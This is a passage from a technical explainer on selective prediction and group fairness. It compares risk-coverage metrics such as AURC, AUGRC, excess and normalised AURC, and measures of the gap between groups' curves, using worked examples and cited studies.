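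The gap in percentage points doesn't always widen when a group falls short of the reference. One example is two groups of equal size whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1 and 0.5.

| | Better group's risk | Worse group's risk | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 points | 1.9 |
| Threshold of 1 | 4.4% | 17.8% | 13.4 points | 4.1 |
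| Group-agnostic reference at the same threshold | 6.4% | 14.0% | 7.5 points | 2.2 |

Abstention lowers both groups' error rates and slightly reduces the difference between them. But the ratio of the error rates more than doubles, and the difference is almost twice what it would be if abstention had ignored group. A claim that abstention "magnifies" a disparity therefore needs to specify the measure.

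### Training for similar accuracy in every group

If large initial gaps cause the problem, reducing them during training should help. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. Training requires a group label for each example, but the finished model can be used on new cases without one.

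The resulting models had much smaller accuracy gaps at full coverage. As coverage fell, accuracy in the worst groups rose consistently, at a rate close to that of the group-agnostic reference. Small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

The theory alone does not predict this success, because the success depends on the whole distribution of margins and group DRO targets only the loss. In these experiments, the margin distributions for the worst group and the whole population also became much more alike.

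The exceptions point to a problem with the test data. In two MultiNLI groups, accuracy dropped at about 20% pooled coverage, where the model answered less than 1% of either group. The researchers inspected the 20 examples from these groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 were mislabelled. At low coverage, a few labelling mistakes can look like confident errors by the model.

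Group DRO did less well when Bu and colleagues judged it by precision on their census data, which they had biased by removing most of the high earners of one sex. It greatly reduced the decline in precision for the worse-off sex, but a gap between the sexes remained at intermediate coverage, and their margin distributions still differed. Similar accuracy at full coverage makes similar curves more likely but does not guarantee them.

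### Requiring every group's error to fall

An evaluator can ask whether abstention helps a group at all, without comparing the group with a reference. Shah and colleagues call their criterion monotonic selective risk. It requires the error in every group to fall or stay the same each time the operator makes the threshold stricter. They define it for regression, measuring risk by mean squared error, but the idea also applies to classification.

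In the worked example, group A meets the criterion and group B fails it. The two MultiNLI groups described above both improve between full and half coverage, even though the gap between them grows. The criterion rules out abstention that harms one group for the sake of the average, but it does not require groups to have equal error rates or benefit equally.

A model meets the criterion if a given confidence score corresponds to the same accuracy in every group. Bu and colleagues prove this for binary classifiers whose scores are calibrated by group, so that, for example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 are positive in each group. For these classifiers, accuracy and precision rise with the threshold in every group, and both start above 50%.

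Calibration by group follows from a stronger condition called sufficiency. A model computes its prediction from features, which are its internal summary of a case. The features are sufficient if knowing the person's group as well would not help predict the outcome.

Shah and colleagues prove the corresponding result for regression. Suppose the features are sufficient, the model predicts the average outcome given those features, and its uncertainty score *v* is the variance of the outcome given the same features. The model answers when *v* is at most τ. The proof has three steps:

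1. Because group adds no information, the expected squared error for a person with uncertainty *v* is exactly *v*, whichever group the person belongs to. A group's mean squared error is therefore the average *v* of its answered members.
2. At threshold τ, every answered member has an uncertainty of at most τ, so the group's mean squared error is at most τ.
3. If the operator relaxes the threshold to a higher value τ′, the newly answered members all have an uncertainty above τ. Adding them raises the average.

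Written as a formula, with *q* as the newly answered members' share of all the group's answered members at τ′,

$$\text{MSE}_d(\tau') = (1-q)\,\underbrace{\text{MSE}_d(\tau)}_{\le\,\tau} + q\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[v \mid \tau < v \le \tau',\, d]}_{>\,\tau}$$

Here *d* stands for the group. A stricter threshold removes the group members with the highest expected error, so the group's error falls. The argument works for classification if we replace *v* with the probability of a wrong answer. In regression, the proof requires only that the mean and variance of the outcome, given the features, are the same in every group, which is a weaker condition than full sufficiency.

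The worked example is far from meeting the condition. In the most confident band, the error rate is 1% for A and 30% for B. In the least confident band, it is 33% for A and 14% for B. Calibration in the pooled data doesn't guarantee calibration within each group. Scores of 96%, 94.5%, 91%, 85% and 73.5% for the five bands would be perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 people as a whole but wrong for both groups.

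Researchers can encourage sufficiency during training. Bu and colleagues fit a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features. They then compare the performance of a person's own group's predictor with that of a randomly chosen group's, and penalise the difference when training the features. On the census data, this aligned the margin distributions and made the precision of the two groups converge quickly as coverage fell, but it somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

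Shah and colleagues used a similar penalty when predicting medical expenses. Men's error rose as coverage fell under ordinary training but stayed roughly flat with the penalty. The test set had only about 200 people, a third of them men, so this is weak evidence that the method is reliable. The theorems also assume exact sufficiency or calibration, which a penalty can only approximate.

### How equal groups can end up with different curves

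An artificial example by Shah and colleagues shows how a confidence score can fit one group and fail another. The task is to predict a number *Y* from two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The majority makes up 90% of the population and the minority 10%. In both groups, the average of *Y* is *X*₁ + *X*₂. The groups differ only in how much *Y* varies around that average:

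$$\text{Majority variance} = 0.1X_1 + 0.15X_2 \qquad \text{Minority variance} = 0.1X_1 + 0.15(1 - X_2)$$

A high *X*₂ thus makes *Y* harder to predict in the majority and easier to predict in the minority. A model without access to group membership can only estimate the variance for the mixture, 0.015 + 0.1*X*₁ + 0.12*X*₂, which rises with *X*₂ because the majority has more weight in the mixture.

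Suppose two people in the minority both have *X*₁ = 0.5. One has *X*₂ = 0.1, an estimated variance of 0.077 and a true variance of 0.185. The other has *X*₂ = 0.9, an estimated variance of 0.173 and a true variance of 0.065. With a cutoff of 0.1, the model answers for the first person and abstains on the second. It should do the opposite, because only the second person's true variance is below the cutoff.

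At full coverage, both groups have a mean squared error of 0.125. The inputs follow the same distribution in both groups, so the model answers the same share of each group at every threshold. At half coverage, the formulas give an error of 0.082 for the majority and 0.140 for the minority. The curves can therefore separate even when the groups have equal coverage and equal error at full coverage, if the score ranks one group badly.

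Ranking people by *X*₁ alone solves the problem, since *X*₁ has the same effect on the variance in both groups. The error at half coverage is then 0.100 for each group. The overall error rises from 0.088 to 0.100 because the ranking no longer uses information that was useful for the majority.

### Results on recent models

Sahoo and colleagues repeated part of the Waterbirds test on three image-and-text models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions, without training them on the bird photographs. With one set of descriptions, the models chose among 200 bird species, and the researchers combined the results into waterbirds and landbirds. The other set consisted of only "waterbird" and "landbird", and the models made many more errors with it. The table shows the highest error rate in any group at target coverages of 90% and 70%, using a confidence score that ranks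 these two-category predictions in the same order as the highest probability does.

| Model | Species names, 90% → 70% | Simple names, 90% → 70% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 30.6% → 24.0% | 57.2% → 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP | 30.0% → 21.4% | 73.0% → 78.6% |
| SigLIP | 6.7% → 3.5% | 51.2% → 52.7% |

Abstention helped where the worst error rate was below 50% and hurt where it was above, as the rule for symmetric margins predicts. The images and models were the same in both columns, so the comparison is a useful test of the rule.

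The pattern still depends on the confidence score. When the researchers ranked cases by the model's raw score for its chosen category, LAION CLIP's worst error rate with the simple names fell slightly, from 68.9% to 67.2%. That score need not be near zero when two categories are almost tied, so the resulting margins may lack the symmetric shape that the rule requires.

With the score used in the table, the worst group's error was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of the six combinations of model and descriptions. For OpenAI CLIP with species names, it was 28.1% at a target coverage of 80%, compared with 22.7% under the reference. On NICO++, which contains photographs of everyday objects in six contexts such as grass and dim light, no model showed a clear excess. The shortfall that Jones and colleagues found therefore persists in newer models on a dataset built around a misleading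 background, but not on every dataset.

Sahoo and colleagues edited images to replace the background behind each bird without changing the bird. When the models used species names, switching between land and water changed their confidence in their original answer 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. This suggests that a background that matches the wrong answer can produce a confident error, and one that conflicts with the right answer can lower the model's confidence in it. The groups in these tests are types of images, so the tests provide no direct evidence about groups of people.

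Language models show a related pattern without a deliberately misleading cue. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared seven models on multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. Accuracy was lower in the African languages. Ranking quality, the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was also lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If the models had to match their English error rate, they could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions.

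Low accuracy and poor ranking are hard to separate here. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the difference in ranking quality almost disappeared. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the difference remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. The data therefore can't show whether the models' confidence is inherently weaker in those languages or whether the questions are harder for the models.

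Grimbly also recalibrated the scores separately for each language. Calibration improved, but the share of questions the models could answer at their English error rate did not change, because the adjustment kept each language's answers in the same order. An adjustment like this would also leave group B's error rate in the worked example rising as the model abstains more. B's error rate is lowest in the least confident band and highest in the most confident one, so calibrating its scores would require reversing their order.

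## Reducing a group's curve to one number

One curve per group is enough to compare two groups under one model, but an evaluator comparing a dozen models or confidence scores usually reduces each curve to a single number. The most common choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and the main alternative is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Both average an error rate over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. They differ in the denominator of that error rate, which affects how much the most confident errors count and whether the groups' results add up to the pooled result.

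### Computing AURC

Geifman and colleagues define AURC as the average selective risk over all thresholds. For one group, the computation has three steps:

1. Sort the group's own cases from highest to lowest confidence.
2. After each case, divide the number of errors so far by the number of cases so far.
3. Average these running error rates.

With *n* as the size of the group,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{(i)}, \qquad R_{(i)} = \frac{\text{errors among the } i \text{ most confident cases}}{i}$$

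Suppose a group has five people and the model is wrong about the second and the fifth. The running error rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.297. This average is the area under the curve plotted against the group's own coverage, because the list contains only the group's members.

Computing the AURC for the five bands of the worked example requires a rule for ties. If a fraction of a band can count as answered, the AURC is 0.033 for group A and 0.244 for group B. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* instead sets the threshold at each person's own score, so everyone in a band gets the selective risk at the end of that band. The AURC is then 0.040 for group A and 0.235 for group B. With scores this coarse, an evaluator needs to state the rule and use the same one for every group.

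Papers also differ in the range of coverage they use. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts the curve at one answered case instead of zero and divides the area by the width of the remaining range, which makes the values slightly larger.

A random ranking gives a flat curve, whose area equals the error at full coverage. For group B that error is 0.20, so B's area of 0.244 is worse than random.

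### How much one error counts

An error at rank *t* enters the running error rate at position *t* and stays in it to the end of the list. At position *k*, it adds 1/*k*. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

In a group of 100, an error on the most confident prediction (rank 1) adds 0.052 to AURC, an error at rank 50 adds 0.007 and an error at rank 100 adds 0.0001. The error at rank 1 counts about seven times as much as the one at rank 50 and about 500 times as much as the one at rank 100. The weights for all 100 ranks add up to 1, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident errors.

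For a very large group, let *G* be the share of its members whose confidence is no higher than that of a given case. The model answers this case whenever coverage *c* is at least 1 − *G*, and an error on it then contributes in proportion to 1/*c*. Its weight is

$$\int_{1-G}^{1}\frac{dc}{c} = -\ln(1-G)$$

The population AURC is the average of this weight times the error. The weights average 1 over the group. A case at the median has a weight of 0.7, one at the edge of the most confident tenth has 2.3, and one at the edge of the most confident hundredth has 4.6. The weight has no upper limit. (AURC computed from a sample is in general a biased estimate of the population value, but it approaches that value as the sample grows.)

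By the same formula, an error at rank 1 adds 0.009 to the AURC of a group of 800 and 0.029 to that of a group of 200. One wrong test label among B's most confident cases can raise B's AURC by that much.

### Generalized risk and AUGRC

A group's generalized risk is the number of errors the model makes on the group's answered cases, divided by all the group's cases. This is Chow's error rate applied to one group, and it equals selective risk times coverage. When the model answers only band 1, B's selective risk is 30%, but its generalized risk is 3% (6 errors among 200 people).

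Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC, which averages this quantity over coverage. Because the denominator is always *n*, an error at rank *t* adds 1/*n* at every position from *t* onwards, and its contribution is

$$\frac{n-t+1}{n^2}$$

In a group of 100, this is 0.010 at rank 1, 0.005 at rank 50 and 0.0001 at rank 100. The weight falls in a straight line. (The appendix of the paper prints *n* − *t* − 1 in the numerator, which would give the last error a negative weight.)

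AUGRC also has an exact formula. Let *e* be the full-coverage error and *q* the ranking quality (the chance that a correct prediction outranks a wrong one). Then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)(1-e)\,e + \tfrac{1}{2}e^2$$

To see why, draw two people from the group at random and set the threshold at the first person's confidence. AUGRC is the probability that the prediction for the second person is wrong and the model answers it. There are two ways this can happen:

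- Both predictions are wrong, which has probability *e*². The second has the higher confidence half the time, which gives ½*e*².
- The first is correct and the second is wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*. The wrong one has the higher confidence with probability 1 − *q*.

AUGRC lies between 0 and ½. For a group with error rate *e*, ranking the predictions at random gives ½*e*, and ranking them perfectly gives ½*e*². In small groups, summing the individual contributions gives a slightly higher value than the formula.

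### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk suits a single threshold, where it is the chance that a prediction given to a patient is wrong, but that an average over all thresholds should measure the risk of an unflagged error for anyone who enters the system, before anyone knows who will receive a prediction. They also require a measure to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same, which AURC does not always do.

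Their toy example ranks 20 predictions in three ways. The first two rankings have the same accuracy and ranking quality but different AURCs. The third has lower accuracy and worse ranking quality than the first but a better AURC. The following rankings of 20 predictions show the same pattern.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | Ranking quality | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
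| 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.050 |
| 9, 10 and 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.079 |

The error at rank 1 accounts for nearly all of the first ranking's AURC.

In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Traub and colleagues found that one confidence method had higher accuracy and better ranking quality than another but a worse AURC. The first method made 446 errors, and four very confident ones produced the first four peaks in its selective risk, at coverages up to about 27%. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may amplify mistakes in the test data.

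The choice of measure often changed which confidence scores ranked highest. When researchers ranked 13 scores on six datasets, AURC and AUGRC gave different top threes on five of the datasets. Each measure's rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test data, which suggests that the disagreement comes from the measures and not from chance.

Whether AURC's weighting is a fault depends on the use. AURC is the expected selective risk for an operator who is as likely to run the model at 1% coverage as at 90%. Few operators are in that position. An operator who plans to have the model answer only the clearest cases has good reason to care about its most confident errors, but would learn more from the curve at the planned coverage, or from a partial area around it, than from either full area.

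Three of the four researchers behind the logarithmic weight accept part of the criticism in later work. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) write that AURC puts extremely large weights on high-confidence examples, whose relative order usually means little. They propose a training loss in which the weight stops rising above a chosen confidence level. This loss is meant to improve calibration, not to replace AURC in evaluation.

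Papers still differ in which measure they use. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AUGRC to compare image classifiers under adversarial attack, where someone alters the images to cause errors. Some of the established methods that were most accurate under attack had comparatively poor AUGRCs. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports both AURC and AUGRC, while Luo and colleagues describe AURC as a popular summary for language models.

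### Two causes of a large area

A group can have a large area under its curve because the model makes many errors there or because its confidence ranks them badly. The AUGRC formula separates these two causes. In the worked example, ranking quality is 0.80 for group A and 0.41 for group B.

| | Full-coverage error | Ranking quality | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 0.80 | 0.023 |
| Group B with A's ranking quality | 20% | 0.80 | 0.052 |
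| Group B | 20% | 0.41 | 0.114 |

Even if confidence ranked errors equally well in both groups, B's area would be more than twice A's. An evaluator who saw only the two areas, 0.023 and 0.052, might blame the confidence score for a difference that comes entirely from the error rates.

The actual gap is 0.091. In the table's order, 0.029 of it comes from the higher error rate and 0.062 from the worse ranking. But these shares depend on the order of the steps. Changing A's ranking quality to B's first, and then its error rate, attributes 0.035 to ranking and 0.056 to errors. Reporting each group's error rate and ranking quality next to its area is therefore safer than splitting the gap into percentages. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with software agents that either act alone or refer a task to a person, similarly reports ranking quality next to AURC, because AURC depends partly on how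 often the agent succeeds overall.

Ranking quality cannot replace the area, because it can rise when a model gets worse. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took a classifier's predictions on 10,000 test images and turned the 300 least confident correct ones into errors. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, but ranking quality rose from 0.937 to 0.981, because most of the errors were now among the least confident predictions. AURC correctly worsened by 38%. The AUGRC formula also gives a worse value, 0.0043 instead of 0.0039.

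Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, reply that real models do not change in this way, since a model's confidence would normally change along with its prediction. Among 523 image classifiers, they found almost no correlation between ranking quality and accuracy (0.03). They also describe two hypothetical models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always equally confident, while the other is right only 40% of the time but has confidence scores that identify every error. An investor who can decline to trade could avoid all losses with the second model, yet the first has the better AURC. The first also has the better AUGRC, 0.025 compared with 0.18.

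These examples support different measures because the model is used differently in each. In a comparison of groups, good ranking quality means that abstention could remove a group's errors efficiently. The group may still be poorly served, because the model may have to abstain on most of the group's members to achieve a low error rate.

An area also doesn't show where two curves cross. Galil and colleagues compare two image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. The first has better accuracy and a better AURC, but it cannot reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, while the second exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%.

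### Excess and normalised AURC

Researchers have tried to remove the effect of the error rate from AURC by comparing it with the best area possible for the same predictions. The curve for a perfect ranking is zero up to a coverage of 1 − *e*. After that only errors remain to be added, so its height at coverage *c* is 1 − (1 − *e*)/*c*. The area under it is

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{best}} = \int_{1-e}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-e}{c}\right)dc = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

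This gives 0.005 for group A and 0.021 for group B. The minimum can be much higher. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small language models on diagnosing patients from their clinical findings. For ultra-rare diseases, the best model put the right disease first in only 4.6% of cases. Even with perfect confidence scores, its accuracy at 10% coverage could not exceed 46%, and its best possible AURC would be 0.81. For less rare diseases, the models were right about 40% of the time, so with a perfect ranking they could answer 10% of those cases without an error.

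Geifman and colleagues subtract the best possible area from the actual one and call the result excess AURC. A perfect ranking has an excess of zero, whatever the error rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that excess AURC equals the gap between the actual and perfect curves, added up over all coverages.

Critics disagree about what the subtraction achieves. Ding and colleagues object that it ignores differences in accuracy, so a model with many errors can look as good as one with few. Galil and colleagues object that the excess still depends on accuracy. They compare two models that each give every prediction the same confidence, so confidence can't distinguish correct predictions from errors. The excess is 0.318 for the model with 20% accuracy and 0.178 for the one with 80%.

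Both objections are correct. Subtraction gives every perfect ranking a score of zero, whatever the model's accuracy. But the excess of a random ranking is −(1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*), which varies with the error rate *e*. It would be 0.095 for group A and 0.179 for group B, so B would appear almost twice as badly ranked even though both rankings were random. Excess AURC works well when the predictions stay fixed and only the confidence score changes, which is not the case for two groups with different error rates. *Better than Average* (2026) meets this condition because it compares ways of turning an image's uncertainty map into one score.

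Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, therefore divide the excess by the excess of a random ranking:

$$\text{normalised AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{e - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}$$

A perfect ranking now scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the error rate. They show why this is needed with the example of an AURC of 0.05, which could come from a model with a 5% error rate and a random ranking, or from a model with a much higher error rate (about 30%, by the formula above) and a perfect ranking.

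| | AURC | Best possible | Excess | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.29 |
| Group B | 0.244 | 0.021 | 0.223 | 1.25 |

B's value of 1.25 again shows a ranking worse than random.

Cattelan and Silva used the measure on 84 image classifiers. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, replacing the confidence score reduced normalised AURC from 0.44 to 0.17 without retraining the model. After they tuned the confidence scores of all 84 models, ranking the models by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. So when all the confidence scores are reasonably good, comparing AURCs may reveal little more than comparing error rates.

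Traub and colleagues respond that normalising does not change the weights. For a given set of predictions, normalised AURC is a linear function of AURC, so the most confident errors still dominate. Normalising AUGRC in the same way, by subtracting its best value, ½*e*², and dividing by *e*(1 − *e*), leaves exactly 1 − *q*. AUGRC and ranking quality therefore always order two confidence scores for the same predictions the same way, so reporting both does not provide a second check.

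All these corrections use a perfect ranking as the standard, which may be impossible to reach. Rabanser and Papernot note that some outcomes cannot be predicted from the available information. Suppose that, given this information, every prediction in a group has the same 20% chance of being wrong. No confidence score could then separate the errors from the correct predictions, and the group's normalised AURC would be about 1. A high value is therefore a reason to look for a better confidence score, but it does not prove that one exists.

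### What happens when the groups are pooled

At a shared threshold, generalized risk adds up over groups. Each group's denominator is its full size, which doesn't change with the threshold. If π_g is group *g*'s share of all cases, and Q and Q_g are the pooled and group generalized risks, then

$$Q(\tau) = \sum_g \pi_g\,Q_g(\tau)$$

At 80% pooled coverage, generalized risk is 4.6% for A (37 of 800) and 15% for B (30 of 200). Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives the pooled 6.7%. Applying the same weights to the selective risks of 5.5% and 23.1% gives 9.0% instead of the pooled 8.4%, because B makes up less than a fifth of the people the model answers.

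The two groups' areas add up only if the evaluator plots generalized risk against pooled coverage, so that each point on the axis corresponds to the same threshold for both groups.

| Measure and horizontal axis | A | B | Weighted by group size | Pooled area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized risk, pooled coverage | 0.026 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Generalized risk, own coverage | 0.023 | 0.114 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
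| Selective risk, pooled coverage | 0.036 | 0.258 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| Selective risk, own coverage | 0.033 | 0.244 | 0.075 | 0.063 |

An evaluator can calculate from the first row that group B contributes 0.0176 of the pooled 0.0382, or 46%, although it makes up 20% of the people. AURC can't be broken down by group in this way.

Pooled and separate AURCs can also differ when the subsets are not groups of people. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* divides its data into five parts and reports that the pooled AURC can differ noticeably from the average over the parts. One reason is that the study rescales confidence separately in each part, so pooling mixes scores that are not comparable.

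### How abstaining on a group lowers its area

The fixed denominator that makes generalized risk add up can also make it misleading. An abstention can remove an error from the numerator but can't add one, so a group's generalized risk cannot rise as the model answers fewer of its members. As pooled coverage falls from 100% to 20%, B's generalized risk falls from 20% to 3%, mostly because the model leaves 180 of B's 200 members without an answer. B's selective risk rises from 20% to 30% over the same range.

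For a more extreme example of the effect on the area, suppose a developer lowers the model's confidence for everyone in B until they all rank below everyone in A, without changing any prediction or the order within either group. The model would then answer nobody in B until it had answered everyone in A, which happens at 80% pooled coverage.

| Area under generalized risk | Original scores | B moved to the bottom |
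|---|---|---|
| A, pooled coverage | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| B, pooled coverage | 0.088 | 0.023 |
| Both groups pooled | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| B, own coverage | 0.114 | 0.114 |

On the pooled axis, B's area falls by about three quarters, to below A's. The pooled area improves as well, so a developer who selects models by pooled AUGRC would choose the version that puts B last. The area on B's own axis stays at 0.114 because the order within B has not changed. That axis avoids the false improvement but does not show that the model has stopped answering B at most thresholds. With either axis, the evaluator needs to report the group's coverage next to its area.

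Another approach is to penalize abstentions, as *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does for language models. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses an amount that depends on how serious the mistake would be, and refusing a question that has an answer loses two points. The final score is the area under the curve of average points, so a model can't improve it simply by refusing everything difficult.

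A similar penalty can be added to generalized risk. If each abstention counts as 0.3 of an error, B's total at 20% pooled coverage is 6 errors plus 54 for the 180 abstentions, or 0.30 per person. This is worse than the 0.20 at full coverage, so the measure now gets worse when the model abstains on most of B. With a penalty below about 0.19, however, it would still improve, because going from full coverage to 20% removes 34 of B's errors and adds 180 abstentions.

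## Measuring the gap between group curves

The model in the worked example has an average selective risk of 4.1% for group A and 24.9% for group B between 20% and 100% pooled coverage. The difference of areas, which is the simplest measure of the gap between two curves, is 20.9 percentage points (calculated before rounding). Evaluators can also use the area between the curves, the largest vertical gap or the worst group's area. The choice of measure can change which of two models appears fairer, and a gap can shrink without the model improving for any group.

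### Four measures

Let *R*_A(*c*) and *R*_B(*c*) be the two groups' selective risks at coverage *c*, measured from coverage *a* to coverage *b*. Then

$$\text{difference of areas} = \int_a^b \big(R_B(c)-R_A(c)\big)\,dc$$

$$\text{area between curves} = \int_a^b \big|R_B(c)-R_A(c)\big|\,dc$$

Dividing either area by *b* − *a* gives an average gap in percentage points, which is easier to interpret. The largest vertical gap is the biggest absolute difference at any coverage in the range. The worst group's area is the largest area under any group's curve, and we can also divide it by *b* − *a*.

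| Pooled coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's risk | 1.1% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| B's risk | 30.0% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| Gap in points | 28.9 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 17.6 | 10.0 |

We can calculate the average gap by joining the points with straight lines and averaging each pair of neighbouring gaps. This gives 26.8, 23.2, 19.6 and 13.8 points for the four intervals, with a mean of 20.9. If fractions of a band count as answered, the curves bend slightly between the points and the mean is 20.5. B's risk is higher at every point, so the area between the curves also gives 20.9. The largest vertical gap is 28.9 points, and the worst group's average risk is 24.9%.

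The size of the gap depends on the horizontal axis. When each group's risk is plotted against its own coverage, the comparison has to start at 22.5%, the lowest coverage at which group A has a measured point. From there to full coverage, the average risk is 3.8% for A and 23.3% for B, a gap of 19.5 points. The 19.5-point gap compares the groups at equal answer rates and the 20.9-point gap compares them at shared thresholds, so neither is the correct gap in general.

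The largest vertical gap depends on one coverage level, often a low one where the model answers few people. Here that level is 20% pooled coverage, where the model answers 20 people in group B. Without it, the largest gap is 24.7 percentage points.

An operator who has already chosen a working point needs the vertical gap at that point more than any average, because a model with a small average gap can still have a large gap there. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same problem when comparing abstention policies by their error rates. A policy that does best at 50–70% coverage but worse than its rivals at 80% can have a good area under its curve and still be a poor choice for an operator who runs the model at 80%.

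### When the curves cross

The difference of areas keeps its sign, so a stretch of coverage where group B does worse can cancel one where group A does worse. Suppose a second model answers the same share of both groups at every threshold, with these results:

| Coverage | Errors in A | Errors in B | A's risk | B's risk | B's risk minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 of 160 | 6 of 40 | 10.0% | 15.0% | +5.0 |
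| 40% | 36 of 320 | 11 of 80 | 11.25% | 13.75% | +2.5 |
| 60% | 60 of 480 | 15 of 120 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 88 of 640 | 18 of 160 | 13.75% | 11.25% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 120 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 15.0% | 10.0% | −5.0 |

Both groups have an average risk of 12.5%, so the difference of areas is zero. But the groups have equal risk only at 60% coverage. The area between the curves gives an average gap of 2.5 percentage points, and the largest vertical gap is 5 points.

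The average absolute gap doesn't show which group does worse. A gap of 2.5 points could come from a model that disadvantages group B at every coverage level, one that disadvantages group A at every level, or one whose curves cross. Absolute gaps also tend to come out too large in small samples.

Reporting both measures solves the problem of direction. Let *P* be the area where B's risk is higher and *N* the area where A's is higher. The difference of areas is *P* − *N* and the area between the curves is *P* + *N*, so

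$$N = \frac{\text{area between curves} - \text{difference of areas}}{2}$$

For the second model, *P* and *N* each contribute 1.25 points to the average. In the original worked example, *N* is zero.

Crossings can also cause a small computing error. If the gap is +2 points at one measured coverage and −2 at the next, averaging the absolute values gives 2 points for the interval. But if each group's curve is drawn as a straight line between those coverages, the two lines cross halfway and the average absolute gap is 1 point. Code that computes the area between curves should find each crossing and compute the area on each side separately.

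### More than two groups

With three or more groups, the evaluator has to decide which pairs of curves to subtract, and six groups already form 15 pairs. A common solution is to report only the difference between the best and worst groups. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), a fairness audit of medical image classifiers, uses a gap of this kind for the area under the ROC curve, but cautions that the size of the gap does not indicate how the difference came about.

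With more than two groups, the area under the worst group's curve works better than the gap between two curves because it doesn't require choosing a pair. It also stays the same when an evaluator adds a group that the model serves well. Suppose two groups have average risks of 10% and 15%, and the evaluator adds a third with 2%. The gap between the highest and lowest average risks grows from 5 to 13 percentage points, although the first two groups' results haven't changed. The worst group's average risk remains 15%.

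When curves cross, the evaluator must still define which group is "worst". Jones and colleagues choose the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage and follow it along the whole curve. The evaluator could instead choose the group with the largest area under its curve. A stricter method takes the highest risk in any group at each coverage and averages those values. For the second model above, this gives 13.75%, while each group's average is 12.5%.

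In their test with three groups, Shah and colleagues check each group's curve for monotonic selective risk instead of computing a single gap figure. The groups are US communities where the Black share of the population is below 1%, from 1% to just under 20%, and 20% or above. All three curves meet the criterion with their method, but without it, the error for the group with the highest Black share does not fall consistently as coverage decreases.

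### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-served group's results improve or because the better-served group's results get worse. Philosophers and lawyers call the second case levelling down.

In the worked example, suppose a developer turns one in nine of group A's correct predictions into errors, chosen at random regardless of confidence. This raises A's errors from 80 to 160 and its full-coverage error rate to 20%, the same as B's.

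| | Original model | After adding errors in A |
|---|---|---|
| A's average risk | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| B's average risk | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Average gap | 20.9 points | 10.2 points |
| Gap at full coverage | 10 points | 0 points |

The average gap falls by half and the full-coverage gap disappears, but nobody in group B is better off and 80 more people in group A receive a wrong prediction. The worst group's area stays at 24.9%, so a developer scored on it would gain nothing from the change, but it also doesn't reflect the harm to group A. The evaluator therefore has to report each group's own area next to any gap.

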